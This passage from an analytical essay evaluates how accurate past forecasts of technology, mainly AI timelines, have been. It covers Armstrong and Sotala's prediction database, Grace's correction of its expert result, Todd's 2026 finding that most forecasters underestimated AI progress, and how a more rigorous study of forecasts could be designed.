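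Three of the ten forecasts are right, or four if a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian teenager met Turing's criterion. That is a higher success rate than the 14% Fye and colleagues found for horizons beyond ten years, but all three clear successes are Moravec's forecasts of computer prices. Of the forecasts about what a machine would do, only Turing's might count as right. The rule also allows a wider margin of error for distant dates, and it gave Moravec's 42-year forecast a window 25 years wide.

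The table leaves out the New York Times's forecast that a flying machine would take a million years, which the writer may not have meant seriously. It also leaves out the predicted dates for an artificial heart, which came mostly from the Apollo programme. Including these forecasts would mostly add misses.

### Did brain arithmetic change the dates?

Researchers couldn't calculate a hit rate for the largest collection of AI predictions, because human-level AI hadn't arrived when they analysed it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 statements made since 1950. Only 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years from the time of writing.

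Armstrong and Sotala singled out a type of argument they called "Moore's law hence AI", in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain. They classed it as a prediction about grind, meaning work that will succeed if people put in enough effort and money. Such a prediction is sound only if AI needs no new insights, and they complained that forecasters often made no case for that assumption.

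Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, which became the paper's best-known result. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. A later breakdown by Armstrong found differences between groups. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

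The mistake accidentally produced a more relevant comparison, between predictions that rested on expert authority and the rest. Of the 62 that rested on expert authority, 34% were for dates 16 to 25 years away. Of the other 33, which included those with explicit models and arguments, 39% were. This is weak evidence that people who calculated a date reached much the same dates as people who relied on intuition. Grace suspected that whether someone gives reasons on a particular occasion is fairly random, and noted that Kurzweil's date hardly changes when he mentions hardware trends. If so, forecasters may often have used the brain to justify a date they already believed.

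### Too soon or too late?

Recent forecasters of AI have mostly underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

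Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

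He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as the natural successor to a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent step on a logarithmic scale is from 10% to 20%. Both are errors about growth rates, like Cotra's main error, although he did not base his forecasts on the brain.

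"Almost everyone" is a bit strong, because forecasters' accuracy depended on the question. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most other tests, though they underestimated AI's score on one hacking test by 20 percentage points. Todd says most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

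Older predictions of AI have a reputation for optimism. In an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's database, the median prediction put AI 30 years away. AI Impacts (2015) found that the six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, put it closer than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. But six public statements may not represent what researchers thought. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that a survey of 63 researchers by the computer scientist Donald Michie in the early 1970s was no more optimistic than modern surveys.

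The old errors also look one-sided because, until a technology arrives, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions of AI, and all 15 had to be too early, because nobody could yet show that a later date was wrong. Before 2054, the survey's 2054 date for solving a famous mathematics problem could fail only by being too late. Forecasts of test scores on a fixed date can miss in either direction, so they are Todd's better evidence.

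Forecasters don't underestimate progress in every field either. Hadshar's superforecasters greatly underestimated spending on AI training, but participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Why the scores are shaky

People remember spectacular failures, so a collection of only well-known forecasts will include many of them. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) deliberately tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI. As of August 2026, one of its five settled forecasts had come true, and the misses included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Two months later, Todd reached almost the opposite conclusion about AI forecasting, mainly because he scored forecasts from panels and surveys as well as from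 famous people.

Analyses of forecasts leave out those without dates. Armstrong and Sotala excluded 162 of their 257 statements for this reason, and Chanute's "no very distant day", the best forecast of flight, would be excluded too. Collectors can also miss forecasts that something won't happen soon. AI Impacts (2015) noted that an earlier version of the AI database left these out, which made the collection look more optimistic than the forecasters were.

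Judges disagree about whether a predicted technology has arrived. One of Kott and Perconti's statements was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Most of the assessors gave it full marks, but one gave it zero. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned of his own predictions credited him with 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%), while the volunteers credited him with 42%.

Even if every forecast were judged correctly, ten cases would be too few to estimate the method's success rate precisely. If three out of ten independent forecasts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A method with Fye and colleagues' long-range success rate of 14% would get at least three out of ten about 15% of the time, so the ten cases in the table can't show that nature-based forecasts succeed more often than ordinary ones.

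The real uncertainty is larger, because that calculation assumes the cases are independent. Moravec's three successful forecasts all depended on computers getting cheaper at roughly the rate he expected. If chips had stopped improving in 1995, all three would probably have failed.

### What a better study would need

In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Muehlhauser looked for large studies of past long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn much from them. He complained about vague wording and missing baselines, and also that forecasters rarely said how confident they were and that very few studies could show which factors made a forecast accurate.

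Researchers testing forecasting from nature should start with a list of biological functions instead of famous forecasts. They could take the list from the chapter headings of physiology textbooks, before checking which functions machines now perform. It would include dull functions, such as filtering blood or gripping a wet surface, and ones that nobody has tried to copy. It would also reveal technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti admitted they hadn't checked for.

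For each function, the researchers would need to fix several things in advance:

- the threshold, with every reasonable way of measuring it, since figures for bird muscle alone differ by a factor of five
- what counts as arrival, such as a first demonstration or a product that people can buy
- which newspapers and journals to search for forecasts, and for which years, keeping the undated ones and the claims of "never"

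For each forecast, researchers would record when engineers passed the threshold and when the machine arrived. Each forecast from nature should be paired with one of the same technology, made at about the same time by someone using another method. Otherwise the comparison might only show that computers are easier to predict than artificial hearts. Judges should see the statements without knowing who made them or how.

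If the true success rate is about 30%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take a list of about 80 independent cases. The 32 problems that AI Impacts listed in 2019 would leave a margin of about 16 points either way. But even with 32 pairs of dates, one for passing the threshold and one for the machine's arrival, forecasters could measure the range of the design lag, which they have so far had to guess.
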